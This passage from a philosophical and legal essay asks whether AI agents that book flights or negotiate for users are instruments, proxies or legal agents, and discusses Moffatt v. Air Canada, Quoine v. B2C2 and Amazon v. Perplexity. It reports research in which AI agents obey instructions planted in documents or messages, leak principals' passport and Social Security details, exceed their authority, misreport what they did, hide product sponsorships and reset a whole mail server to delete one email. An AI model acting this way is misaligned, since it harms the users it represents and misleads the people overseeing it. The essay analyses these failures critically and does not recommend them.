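Nyholm describes the same problem with cars. The traveller sets the end, getting to the grocery store, and the manufacturer determines the means. He proposes asking who supervises the car, who can start or stop it, whose driving preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands how it works. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that each question may have a different person as its answer. The traveller and the programmer are not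 on the same team and may want different things. If the car crashes, it isn't clear whether the person who chose the destination is responsible or the people behind the navigation software are.

We can more easily say whose instrument something is if we ask about a particular result. Ana uses a vending machine to get a can of lemonade, and the company uses the same machine to sell her one. Neither needs to share the other's intention, and neither one's purpose is the machine's whole purpose. In the same way, Ana uses the AI agent to get to Oslo, while the travel company uses it to earn money.

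These aims can conflict. Suppose the travel company has set the AI agent to prefer airlines that pay the company a commission, so that Ana pays €40 more than she needed to. If the company told her, she made an informed purchase from a biased seller. If the company hid this, it used the program to take an extra €40 from her. It also used Ana, as the doctor used the nurse, because she authorized a payment without knowing what it was for. She still booked the flight, but the extra cost was the company's doing as well as hers.

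This method does not cover results that nobody wanted, such as the crash. Nobody used the car as an instrument for crashing, so the only question left is who failed to take care. De Jong doubts that this will always be enough, because several unconnected groups may have written parts of the software, and their small shares of blame may together seem too small for the harm.

AI agents can also hire human workers for tasks in the physical world, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses. Suppose Ana's AI agent finds that she has left her passport at her parents' house and pays a courier to fetch it. The courier freely and knowingly takes the job, so he is not her instrument, whether or not the AI agent is. But she hired him only if sending the offer was her own act, which is easy to explain if the AI agent that sent it was her instrument.

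## Whether an AI agent can be a proxy

If the AI agent that hired the courier was not Ana's instrument, it may have been her proxy, as Ben would have been if he had made the same call. Ana gave it a task, a budget and her card details, and the courier took its offer to be hers. Someone who denies that it was her proxy can argue as follows:

1. A proxy acts intentionally.
2. A proxy accepts the role.
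3. A proxy does what it does because the principal has authorized it.
4. A proxy can answer for what it does.
5. Every AI agent fails at least one of these conditions.
6. So no AI agent is a proxy.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must hold either that at least one of the four conditions is unnecessary or that some AI agent meets them all. Most of the conditions come from Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez, who were thinking of human proxies.

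It also matters whose proxy the AI agent is supposed to be. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous draft on AI and the law of agency, gives the example of a traveller who tells Alaska Airlines' AI agent to find her a flight to Seattle for under $300. The agent may serve her well, but she is a customer and it works for the airline. Ana's AI agent is a better candidate for a proxy, because it deals with airlines for her.

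### Acting intentionally

In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez holds that a proxy action consists of two intentional events, one performed by the principal and one by the proxy. Ludwig likewise says in *Proxy Assertion* that a status role requires its holder to exercise her agency intentionally in that role. This condition is hard to dispute, because if Ben booked Ana's flight while sleepwalking, she might get a ticket, but he would not have been acting as her proxy.

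It is less clear that AI agents fail the condition. Ana's AI agent represents fares and arrival times, aims to get her to Oslo by Friday evening, and picks the 10:40 because it arrives in time and costs least. If that is enough for having beliefs and a goal, as Köhler's functionalism implies, the agent buys the seat intentionally. Desai and Riedl, who deny that software has any agency, would have to say what is missing. If they say consciousness, they would have to explain why intention requires it.

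Cheong, Hua and colleagues raise a different doubt in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. Outsiders can bribe or persuade a human representative, but they cannot directly alter his reasoning. The company that provides an AI agent shapes its reasoning directly through training, and strangers can influence it by planting text in a document that it reads. This is a problem for Garcia-Godinez, who requires a proxy to decide autonomously. But it does not show that the AI agent acts unintentionally, since someone raised in a cult still acts intentionally when he follows its teachings.

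### Accepting the role

On Garcia-Godinez's account, a proxy must accept its role, but a company that deploys an AI agent has only given it a function.

Ludwig is less strict, since he allows that people can have some status roles, such as defendant or prisoner of war, without accepting them. Perhaps people can also be proxies without accepting the role. Suppose a general besieging a city forces a captured officer to read his terms aloud at the gate. The officer is unwilling, but the general has still offered terms through him. One could reply that the officer accepted the role, under duress, by reading the terms when he could have refused. But then an AI agent that starts a task it could have declined has accepted its role too.

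Acceptance can also mean taking on an obligation, as Inês did when she agreed to speak for the tenants. An AI agent can do this only if it is a moral agent. In this sense, whether it can accept a role depends on whether it can answer for what it does, so the second condition adds little to the fourth.

Ana's dog never accepted a role either, but a doorbell could have done the dog's job at the auction. The AI agent had to compare flights to pick the 10:40, which a doorbell could not do, so the agent's role is more like Ben's than the dog's.

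### Acting because of the authorization

Ana's brother was not her proxy when he sold her car, because he had forgotten her authorization. An AI agent can act because of an authorization only if it keeps track of who gave the authorization and what it covers.

Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can reliably act as proxies. An AI agent processes the user's request, the web pages it visits and the emails it opens as a single body of text, and it has no dependable way to verify who is giving it instructions. They describe a case in which someone gained administrator access by using the owner's display name in a new chat channel. In another, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent.

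In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested how 17 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. The principal tells the model which offers it may accept alone, which it must ask about first, and which it must refuse. The models accepted an offer or shared a protected document without the necessary approval in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. When the principal tightened her limit partway through a negotiation, 13 percent of the agreements that followed met only the old limit. When the other side planted an instruction in a message, models followed it in 5 to 57 percent of cases. One model sent its principal's passport number and home address to a company that claimed to need them for a compliance check.

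These results show that AI agents are unreliable, but not that they never act because of an authorization. A bank clerk who obeys a forged letter is also mistaken about his authority, but he acts on real authority the rest of the time.

A proxy also has to work out what its authorization covers when the principal has not said so explicitly. Staying within a limit isn't enough either. A prepaid card with €300 on it will never let Ana spend €301, but the card isn't acting on her authority. Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want even when their stated objectives are incomplete. Suppose Ana never told her AI agent not to use her employer's discount code. If the agent doesn't use it because it infers that she has no right to use it for private trips, it is responding to her authorization in a way a card cannot. Some AI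 agents can probably do this some of the time, so the third condition does not rule them all out.

### Answering for what it does

According to Garcia-Godinez, the principal and the proxy each expect to benefit from their arrangement, and each accepts the risk of having to answer for wrongdoing and pay for the damage. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes other philosophers who make similar points. Philip Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise or an assertion, and Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility cannot be bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests.

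Several of these philosophers conclude that a machine makes "proxy assertions", which are really the assertions of the people who designed or deployed it. Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* distinguishes such machines from telephones and printed books, which only transmit messages someone has already composed. A chatbot can be the original source of a message and still speak for a company.

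"Proxy" has a weaker sense here than it does for Garcia-Godinez. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has thirty days to return a coat, the shop has told her so, just as it would have with a printed notice. The chatbot need not assert anything itself, so counting its words as the shop's proxy assertion does not show that it is an agent. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) add in *The Testimony Gap* that machine "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

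Löhr thinks this account works for simple assistants but not for ones that keep learning after someone buys them. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that comes with a warning that it will make mistakes while it gets to know its owner. If the owner uses it to order chocolate, Amazon owes her the chocolate. But if she tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food, Löhr thinks it would be futile to complain to Amazon, which has no control over what the assistant learned and did not sell her a defective product. Yet the assistant said it would turn on the oven. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we should broaden our idea of responsibility to include them. He prefers to broaden it, because otherwise we would have no words for what chatbots do.

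The alternative is not as bad as Löhr suggests. We say that a clock tells the wrong time without thinking that it has misinformed anyone as a person would. Similarly, the owner can say that her assistant "promised" to turn on the oven while knowing that nobody has broken a promise to her.

A better objection is that being a proxy may not require much responsibility. In Germany a seven-year-old can represent an adult in buying a bicycle, though few people would hold him fully responsible for a bad bargain. But someone can ask the boy why he agreed to the price, and he may be embarrassed. An AI agent can also produce an explanation, but Cheong and colleagues cite research in which models gave plausible reasons for their answers and left out what had influenced them, such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples. People misreport their reasons too, so this is a difference of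 degree. The larger difference is that the boy cares whether he did well. Of the four conditions, today's AI agents most clearly fail the responsibility condition, even in a weakened form.

### Computers as surrogate agents

In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers (2009) compared computers with stockbrokers, lawyers and performers' managers, who pursue a client's interests. Such people follow what philosophers call role morality, the special rules that come with acting for somebody else. Philosophers had usually asked whether computers could be like persons who pursue their own interests within moral limits, which Johnson and Powers suggested was the wrong place to start.

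On this model, a client authorizes a surrogate to do a range of things, and a user runs a program for a similar purpose. Both the surrogate and the program receive information and have to work within constraints. But human surrogates often have a duty to find out what they need to know and keep it up to date, whereas a program's information depends on its design and its user. Clients can also sue a surrogate who falls below the usual standard of diligence. Johnson and Powers therefore suggest developing standards for computer agents, perhaps before putting them to use. They also ask whether a program can know when to give information about its client to a government or a marketing agency. Liu's results are discouraging on this point. When the other side in a negotiation asked for the last four digits of a principal's Social Security number "for security", one model supplied them, although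 the negotiation did not require them.

Johnson and Powers also claim that artifacts, conscious or not, have a kind of intentionality because they are directed at human capabilities and behaviour. This kind of intentionality is too weak to show that computers act intentionally, since a staircase is directed at people's ability to climb but doesn't intend anyone to climb it.

Another difficulty with comparing computers to human surrogates is that a human surrogate is already a moral agent when she takes the job. Johnson and Powers acknowledge that she has a personal interest in fulfilling the role. If her client wants something outrageous, she can weigh the role against everything else she cares about and resign. Role morality adds rules to a morality she already has. The rules of a role can also apply to something that has no morality, as the rules of chess apply to a bishop. The comparison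 therefore gives people standards for judging computers, but it doesn't show that computers are moral agents.

Both philosophers have also written about the question separately. Johnson's article *Computer systems: Moral entities but not moral agents* argues that the designer, the artifact and the user all play a part in an action, and that moral evaluation should cover all three. Powers later defended a position that he said builds on the joint work but "departs significantly" from it, and wrote of computers' evolution towards agency.

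*Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law journal article about personal AI systems, distinguishes the capability to do things for people from the relationship in which one party acts for another. Most of the parallels Johnson and Powers draw concern capability, and AI agents are far more capable now than programs were in 2009. Recent legal writing has concentrated on the separate question of whether anyone stands in the right relationship to the client.

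### Loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience

Cheong and colleagues discuss four duties that American agency law imposes on representatives and argue that AI agents cannot fulfil any of them.

Loyalty means putting the principal's interests first. An AI agent's provider can build its own interests into the program through training and through instructions the user never sees. In a test of 23 models that Cheong and colleagues cite, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

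Disclosure means telling the principal what she would want to know, but AI agents often misreport what they have done. One told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, but it had only removed them from a file, and they were still in the text of the session. AI agents are also poor at estimating how much computation a task will take. The amount a model used on the same coding task varied by up to a factor of 30 between runs.

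Care means working as competently as a reasonable representative would. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 14 leading AI agents whose reliability had not improved as much as their accuracy over 18 months. In one case, an AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Cheong and colleagues add that brokers and surgeons have licensing exams, professional codes and malpractice cases that establish what counts as careful work, while benchmarks only rank AI agents.

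Obedience means following lawful instructions, refusing unlawful ones and staying within one's authority. Models lose track of users' constraints, especially in long conversations, and people can get around the safeguards meant to make models refuse harmful requests.

Liu's experiment tests some of these duties together. A negotiation counts as a "faithful success" if the model reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models managed this in 6 to 75 percent of negotiations, and 48 percent of their agreements involved at least one breach. They often revealed the principal's limit. One asked an internet company for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint if she got less than $145, and the company gave her $145.

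Liu did not test the most capable commercial models, and the simulated opponents exploited disclosures more ruthlessly than today's AI negotiators tend to. But even a perfect measurement of these failures would not show that AI agents can't be representatives. A broker who reveals his client's limit is still a broker, and the client can complain because the broker had a duty not to reveal it. These failures also don't disqualify an AI agent as a proxy in Garcia-Godinez's sense, since he denies that proxies must serve their principals' best interests.

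Cheong and colleagues make another argument, which would still apply if models improved. The law makes human representatives behave loyally by giving them something to lose, and an AI agent has nothing to lose. Its good conduct has to come from training and instructions, so someone else must write the duty in advance as a design specification.

They also argue that an AI agent cannot be wholly loyal to its user, because one that ignored its provider's safety rules to serve her would help her commit crimes. This is less convincing, since human representatives also have to refuse unlawful instructions, and nobody thinks a lawyer is disloyal for doing so. The threat to loyalty comes from the provider's commercial interests.

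If the AI agent can't owe these duties, the company behind it might. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI would be the author's representative. The AI agents couldn't even be subagents, whom a representative appoints to do part of the work, because a subagent is personally liable to the principal (here, the author) and has to put the principal's interests above the representative's.

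Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe loyalty, care, good faith and candour to people who use an assistant over a long period. The developer keeps control over how the assistant behaves, while the user comes to rely on the assistant and cannot check what the developer is doing. Lange holds that the developer accepts these duties by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, even if the contract disclaims them. The developer thereby supplies the acceptance that the program cannot give. The argument may not cover a model that someone downloads and runs on her own computer.

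### When good performance is enough

For some purposes, it may not matter whether an AI agent owes Ana a duty, as long as it acts as a dutiful representative would. Liu's benchmark includes a program that follows fixed rules, such as asking before it accepts an offer in the range that needs approval. It achieved faithful success in 92 percent of scenarios, though Liu wrote it knowing how the benchmark generates them. On average, it captured 70 percent of the possible gain above the principal's limit. When Liu added one sentence that disclosed the limit, the gain fell to zero, so someone selling a bicycle would do better with this program than with a devoted friend who reveals the seller's limit.

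People can also enforce some duties from outside the agent. Liu added a code check that blocked one model from taking binding steps without approval, which prevented nearly all the unauthorized agreements. The check did not stop the model from revealing secrets, because it did not inspect messages.

Good performance is enough for an airline that wants a paying passenger, and it may be enough for Ana if she only wants a cheap seat, but people can want more than that from a representative. Lange holds that a developer can breach its duties to users without harming them. If the travel company secretly prefers airlines that pay it commission, and this happens to lead Ana to the cheapest ticket, she loses nothing. The company has still been disloyal to her, which a test of results would miss.

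### Three ways to describe the AI agent

When people say that an AI agent acts on its user's behalf, they may mean that it is a full proxy, that it is a proxy in a weaker sense, or that it is a device whose outputs people accept as the user's acts.

Someone who thinks that AI agents are full proxies accepts all four conditions and thinks that at least some AI agents meet them all. On this view, Ana's AI agent took on an obligation to her when it started work, and if it misused her employer's discount code, she could blame it as she would blame Ben. This treats the AI agent as a moral agent, which would presumably affect what people owe it as well as what it owes them. Broadening the idea of responsibility, as Löhr suggests, would make the view easier to accept. But if a chatbot can be responsible in the broader sense even though nothing is bad for it, the fourth condition may require a different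 kind of responsibility.

The device view accepts the argument and its conclusion. Ana booked the flight because she and the airline treat what the program sends as her order, much as customers and a drinks company treat the workings of a vending machine as sales. This explains the booking without attributing obligations or even intentions to the program. The drawback is that the program, like the vending machine, has no authority to exceed, so if it spends €350, it has malfunctioned or Ana has set it up badly. The device view also has to treat the choice of the 10:40 as an incidental part of the mechanism, although Ana wanted the program for making that choice.

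The thin-proxy view rejects the fourth condition, and it also rejects the second if accepting a role means taking on an obligation. It keeps the other two but interprets them functionally, so a thin proxy pursues goals and adjusts its actions to what its principal has authorized. This distinguishes AI agents from vending machines and from Ana's dog, and it allows Ana to say that the program went beyond its authority. But whether a program is a thin proxy is then a matter of degree. A model that obeys strangers' planted instructions half the time barely qualifies, and its user may not be able to tell.

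A thin proxy also lacks much of what makes a human proxy valuable. Ben can share the blame, and he can refuse a job because he thinks it is wrong and stand by his refusal. If Ana's AI agent is a thin proxy, a person or a company has to answer for what it does.

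## How the law has classified software that acts for people

Courts and legislators had to decide whom software can legally bind long before any program could plan a trip. They have mostly treated software as an instrument of whoever uses it, but for different reasons, few of which concern whether the program makes choices.

### Why a program is not a legal agent

The 2006 Restatement defines agency in terms of consent and control, and it addresses computer programs separately, in comment e to section 1.04. Under that comment, a principal or an agent must be a person, meaning something that can have legal rights and owe legal duties. Animals, inanimate objects and programs don't qualify. The comment states that at present "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user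 faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty instrument.

This argument is about legal capacity, so it doesn't depend on what a program can do. A company can be an agent because the law lets it own property and owe debts, even though it can only make decisions through people. A sheepdog decides for itself which way to run, but it can't be an agent because it has no legal capacity.

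The law also requires little capacity of agents who are persons. Under the American Law Institute's section on capacity, any person can ordinarily have the power to affect another's legal relations, and the actor's own capacity limits only the duties and liabilities he takes on by acting. A boy could therefore buy a bicycle for Ana and owe her very little if he did it badly.

The comment moves from "not an agent" to "instrument", but the second doesn't follow from the first. The man who campaigns for a friend, for example, is neither her legal agent nor her instrument. The drafters could treat programs as instruments because nearly all of them plainly were in 2006, and the words "at present" suggest they meant to describe the programs of their time.

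### Contracts with no human on one side

If a program cannot be an agent, lawyers need another way to explain how it can conclude a sale. American states adopted one in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute now in force in every state except New York. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to messages, without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or the resulting terms.

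The drafters' official comment calls an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. That person is generally responsible for the results because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". The comment on contracts adds that the intention needed to form a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine.

This explanation works well for a shopkeeper whose computer reorders flour when stocks fall below ten sacks, because he chose both the product and the threshold. Ana did not program her AI agent and had no particular flight in mind. But she used it so that an airline would treat its order as hers, which is probably all the intention contract law requires.

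Another official comment gives three cases that are close to the ways Ana might book her flight. A person types her name on an emailed purchase order, an employee types it for her with her authority, or her computer issues the order as programmed. The drafters attribute the order to her in all three cases and say other law would do the same if the order were on paper. The statute can thus attribute an order to Ana whether Ben or the program places it, though the comments still describe the program as a tool.

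The Act and the Restatement agree about programs for different reasons. Under the Restatement, a program is not an agent because it cannot have rights and duties. The Act's drafters call it a tool because it has no will of its own, a reason that would no longer hold if a program acquired one. They thought it conceivable that artificial intelligence would produce programs that act autonomously and not just automatically, and that courts could then interpret the Act's definition to account for the new abilities.

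If an individual orders 20 tickets when she wants two, a human clerk may well query the order. If she makes such a mistake with another party's electronic agent, and the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it, the Act also lets her undo the transaction, provided she reports the error promptly and has not benefited from what she received.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own legislation. It covers automated systems, including those that use AI. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to perform it.

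The second rule treats the system as an instrument, since it depends on who used the system and not on whether anyone authorized it. Because of the words "for that purpose", the purchase is still Ana's even if the travel company uses the same program to earn a commission. The first rule is more like her arrangement with the auctioneer about her barking dog, since the parties themselves decide which acts count as whose.

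The Model Law also covers unexpected actions by the software. Suppose Ana's AI agent orders 200 seats to Oslo. The airline may not rely on the order if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and the airline knew, or should have known, that she didn't. If the agent instead pays €350 when she told it to stop at €300, the airline has no reason to suspect anything, so she is bound by the purchase. The Model Law starts from what Ana could have expected, as one would with a machine, rather than from what she had authorized, as a lawyer would with a human representative.

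### Air Canada's chatbot

A small claim in Canada concerned a company that denied responsibility for its software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after the trip. Moffatt applied after his trip, and Air Canada refused him the reduction.

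In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and could not explain why a customer should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

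So the tribunal classed the chatbot with notices and vending machines. But Air Canada would have lost even if the chatbot had been its legal agent, because a company is usually liable for what its representatives tell customers on its behalf. Air Canada needed the chatbot to be something nobody is responsible for, and neither classification allows that.

Riedl and Desai cite the episode as an example of what they call the errant tool problem, in which software exceeds its user's wishes. They say the chatbot authorized a lower fare, which goes further than the decision. Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly misinformed him, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a chatbot could agree to a price.

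### Whose knowledge counts

A contract can also depend on what somebody knew, which is hard to establish when a program makes the contract. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut the exchange's own trading program off from outside market data, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. The trading firm B2C2 still had a program running there, which its founder, Maxime Boonen, had written to offer ether, another cryptocurrency, at ten bitcoins each whenever it lacked reliable prices. That was about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software then automatically closed the positions of customers who had traded on borrowed money, buying ether for them at B2C2's price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

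Quoine argued the trades were void. Its customers had mistakenly believed they would trade at something like the market price, and contract law doesn't let one party knowingly exploit another's fundamental mistake. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

The trial judge, Simon Thorley, observed that both programs were deterministic, meaning they did only what they were programmed to do. He compared them to a robot in a car factory and a kitchen blender. Since such machines have no knowledge, he looked at what the programmer knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal took the same approach and considered Boonen's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades happened. Boonen had chosen the price to protect his firm if market data failed, and had not expected that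 only someone making a mistake would accept it. The majority upheld the judgment that Quoine had broken its contract.

This fits an instrument, because the only plans involved are its user's. If B2C2 had employed a trader who watched the screen and seized the chance, her knowledge would have counted as the firm's, just as Ben's knowledge of the cracked bicycle frame counted as Ana's. Oddly, the firm avoided having that knowledge by using a program. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have prevented this by asking what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought if she had known the circumstances at the time.

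Suppose an airline lists a seat to Oslo at €3 by mistake. Ana's AI agent writes in its log that the fare is probably an error, then buys the seat. Ana never looks at the log, and the people who trained the model have never heard of the flight. On the majority's approach, apparently nobody knew about the mistake, even though the agent had noted it in the log. If the law treated the program as Ana's representative, its knowledge would count as hers, and the airline could say that she had taken advantage of its mistake. The judges did not have to address this problem because the programs before them were deterministic. Mance's approach would resolve it without deciding whether an AI agent knows anything.

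### Who goes into the shop

The clearest test of the classification so far is Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the shop. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Perplexity chose not to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon detect when a customer had switched on the agent and block it.

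Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, thought the question was close but ordered Perplexity to stay out while the case went on. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she reasoned that a website's ban can make an AI agent's access unlawful even if the account's owner has allowed it. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, suspended the order about a week later.

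Perplexity compared the Assistant to the feature that fills in a saved address, Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reports. Amazon replied that no such feature takes instructions from a company's servers about how to move around a shop. At the hearing, Stockopedia reports, Judge Eric Tung suggested another analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

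On 4 August 2026 the court decided for Perplexity, after considering whether the Assistant, Perplexity or the user had entered Amazon's computers. It excluded the Assistant because "whoever" refers to a person, and however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains why the court also excluded Perplexity. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. That left the user, who enters with the Assistant's help.

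The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had entered unlawfully, its users might have committed a crime by helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted that.

The statement that the Assistant is a tool attracted the most attention, but it could not decide the case alone. A tool can have more than one user, as a vending machine does, and Amazon complained that Perplexity was using this one too. Perplexity won because of how the data travelled. If Ana walks through a warehouse while a friend on the phone tells her where to turn, she has entered it and he has not, even if she follows his every word. If she lends him her key and he goes in for her, he has entered it. Comet falls somewhere between the two, because the browser that accesses Amazon's site is on Ana's own computer but its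 directions come from Perplexity.

In the earlier case of *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable under the federal Act for causing messages to appear on Facebook. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the judges mostly discussed authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that the company itself had accessed Facebook's servers. An AI agent that runs on its maker's own servers and logs in from there might be closer to *Power Ventures* than to Comet. The legal answer to who accessed a site can thus depend on an engineering choice that makes no difference to who wanted the kettle or what picked it.

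McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision and stresses how narrow it is. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agentic AI and had not decided whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the case alongside McCarthy, compares it with a copyright case about a remote video recorder, in which a court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. He thinks the law will treat a provider as the one who acts once it does enough to help its users, but that nobody can yet say how much is enough.

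Goldman also asks where the decision leaves users. If they are the ones who enter the shop, they may also be the ones breaking its rules, and the judges noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since used those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes how in September it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a notice that access by an unauthorized AI agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A spokesperson compared such products with food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The notice relies on the customer's contract, as if Muse were her instrument, while the comparison treats Meta as a business that acts between the customer and the shop, more like Ben.

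Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). That claim would avoid the dispute about tools, because employees are people whose acts can count as the company's.

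Amazon's case against Perplexity was still open in December 2026. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on December 1 the judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. The appeals court based its reasoning on a browser running on the user's own machine, so the answer might differ if the mobile version connects to Amazon differently.

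### Agency law by analogy

Some scholars think that lawyers should borrow more from agency law, despite what the Restatement implies. Jonathan Zittrain, quoted by Desai and Riedl, wants society "to take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense". Noam Kolt uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, such as users who have less information than the program and can't monitor it, though he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives and monitoring will work on software. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They would judge what the systems do by objective standards of conduct and hold the people behind them responsible, which would make Hinderaker's question unnecessary.

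Desai and Riedl argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that rewards and penalties can't control software the way they control people. They would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask engineers to design software that does both. Their approach would rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which one program can send another a fixed set of requests. Unlike a human representative, who can exceed her authority and face the consequences later, a program that can send only permitted requests cannot go beyond them. Desai and Riedl also want developers to make the duty of loyalty, which computer science has neglected, an aim of training, and to let users see explanations of what a program did or is about to do.

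This is a good way to control software that uses such interfaces. The Assistant doesn't appear to be confined this way, because it works from pictures of ordinary web pages, as a shopper would. What it may do there depends on its training, its instructions and what the shop manages to block.

Desai and Riedl also worry that the language of representation helps those who claim that software is, or soon will be, conscious or generally intelligent. That is a reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong. Both camps take questions about authority and loyalty from agency law, and they disagree mainly about whether the answers should be legal duties or engineering requirements.

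If Ana's AI agent spends €350, she has to pay the airline under either approach. On the instrument view, she used the program to buy the ticket. If one applies agency law by analogy, the question is whether the airline reasonably believed, because of something Ana did, that the program had authority. The American Law Institute calls this apparent authority. Ana gave the program her card details and told it to buy, and the airline could not see her limit, so the test is met. The approaches can differ only on whether Ana can recover the extra €50. Riedl and Desai point out that a human representative who overspends has to make up the difference, so Ben would owe Ana €50. The program can't pay her, so the agency analogy helps her only if it leads to a claim against the company that provides the program.

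The Model Law's default rule and agency law may also give different results when a stranger hijacks the program. Suppose Ana's AI agent reads a page with hidden instructions to buy a ticket for someone called Tom, and the agent buys it. Under the Model Law's default rule, one could argue that the purchase is Tom's because he used the system to make it. Under agency law, the airline could again rely on appearances and hold Ana to the purchase.

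Agency law's rules on disclosure don't fit the dispute with Amazon well either. Riedl and Desai explain that these rules help a third party learn that a principal exists and decide whether to deal with it. Amazon already knew who the principal was, because the customer had logged into her own account. It complained about a hidden intermediary and wanted to know whether an AI agent was doing the browsing.

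### What a legal classification can settle

Buying, unlike killing, depends on what other people accept, so whether Ana has bought a ticket is partly a legal matter. A statute that treats her program's order as hers helps to make it hers. The law can therefore settle whether she bought a seat on the 10:40, as well as what she owes and whom the airline can sue.

The law cannot settle by declaration whether the program chose the 10:40 flight, because choosing a flight doesn't depend on anyone's acceptance. Some scholars propose legal personhood for groups of AI agents, but if a legislature declared AI agents to be persons, they would select flights exactly as they do today. The Ninth Circuit's wording is consistent with this, since it called the Assistant a tool only "for statutory purposes".

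Roman law shows why such classifications should not be read too broadly. It treated slaves as property, yet if a master authorized a deal, the other party could sue the master on the contract his slave had made. Classifying the slave as property settled who could sue whom, but it did not make him a mere tool, and neither did Aristotle's description of a slave as a "living tool".

The comparison with slaves shows that a legal system can class someone who decides and negotiates as a thing. It doesn't show that AI agents are like slaves, who were moral agents whatever the law called them. The law can also class something without a mind of its own as a person, as it does with companies. To find out whether a second agent took part in Ana's errand, one has to look at how the program picks a flight, which none of these courts had to do.

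## Responsibility and excuses under each model

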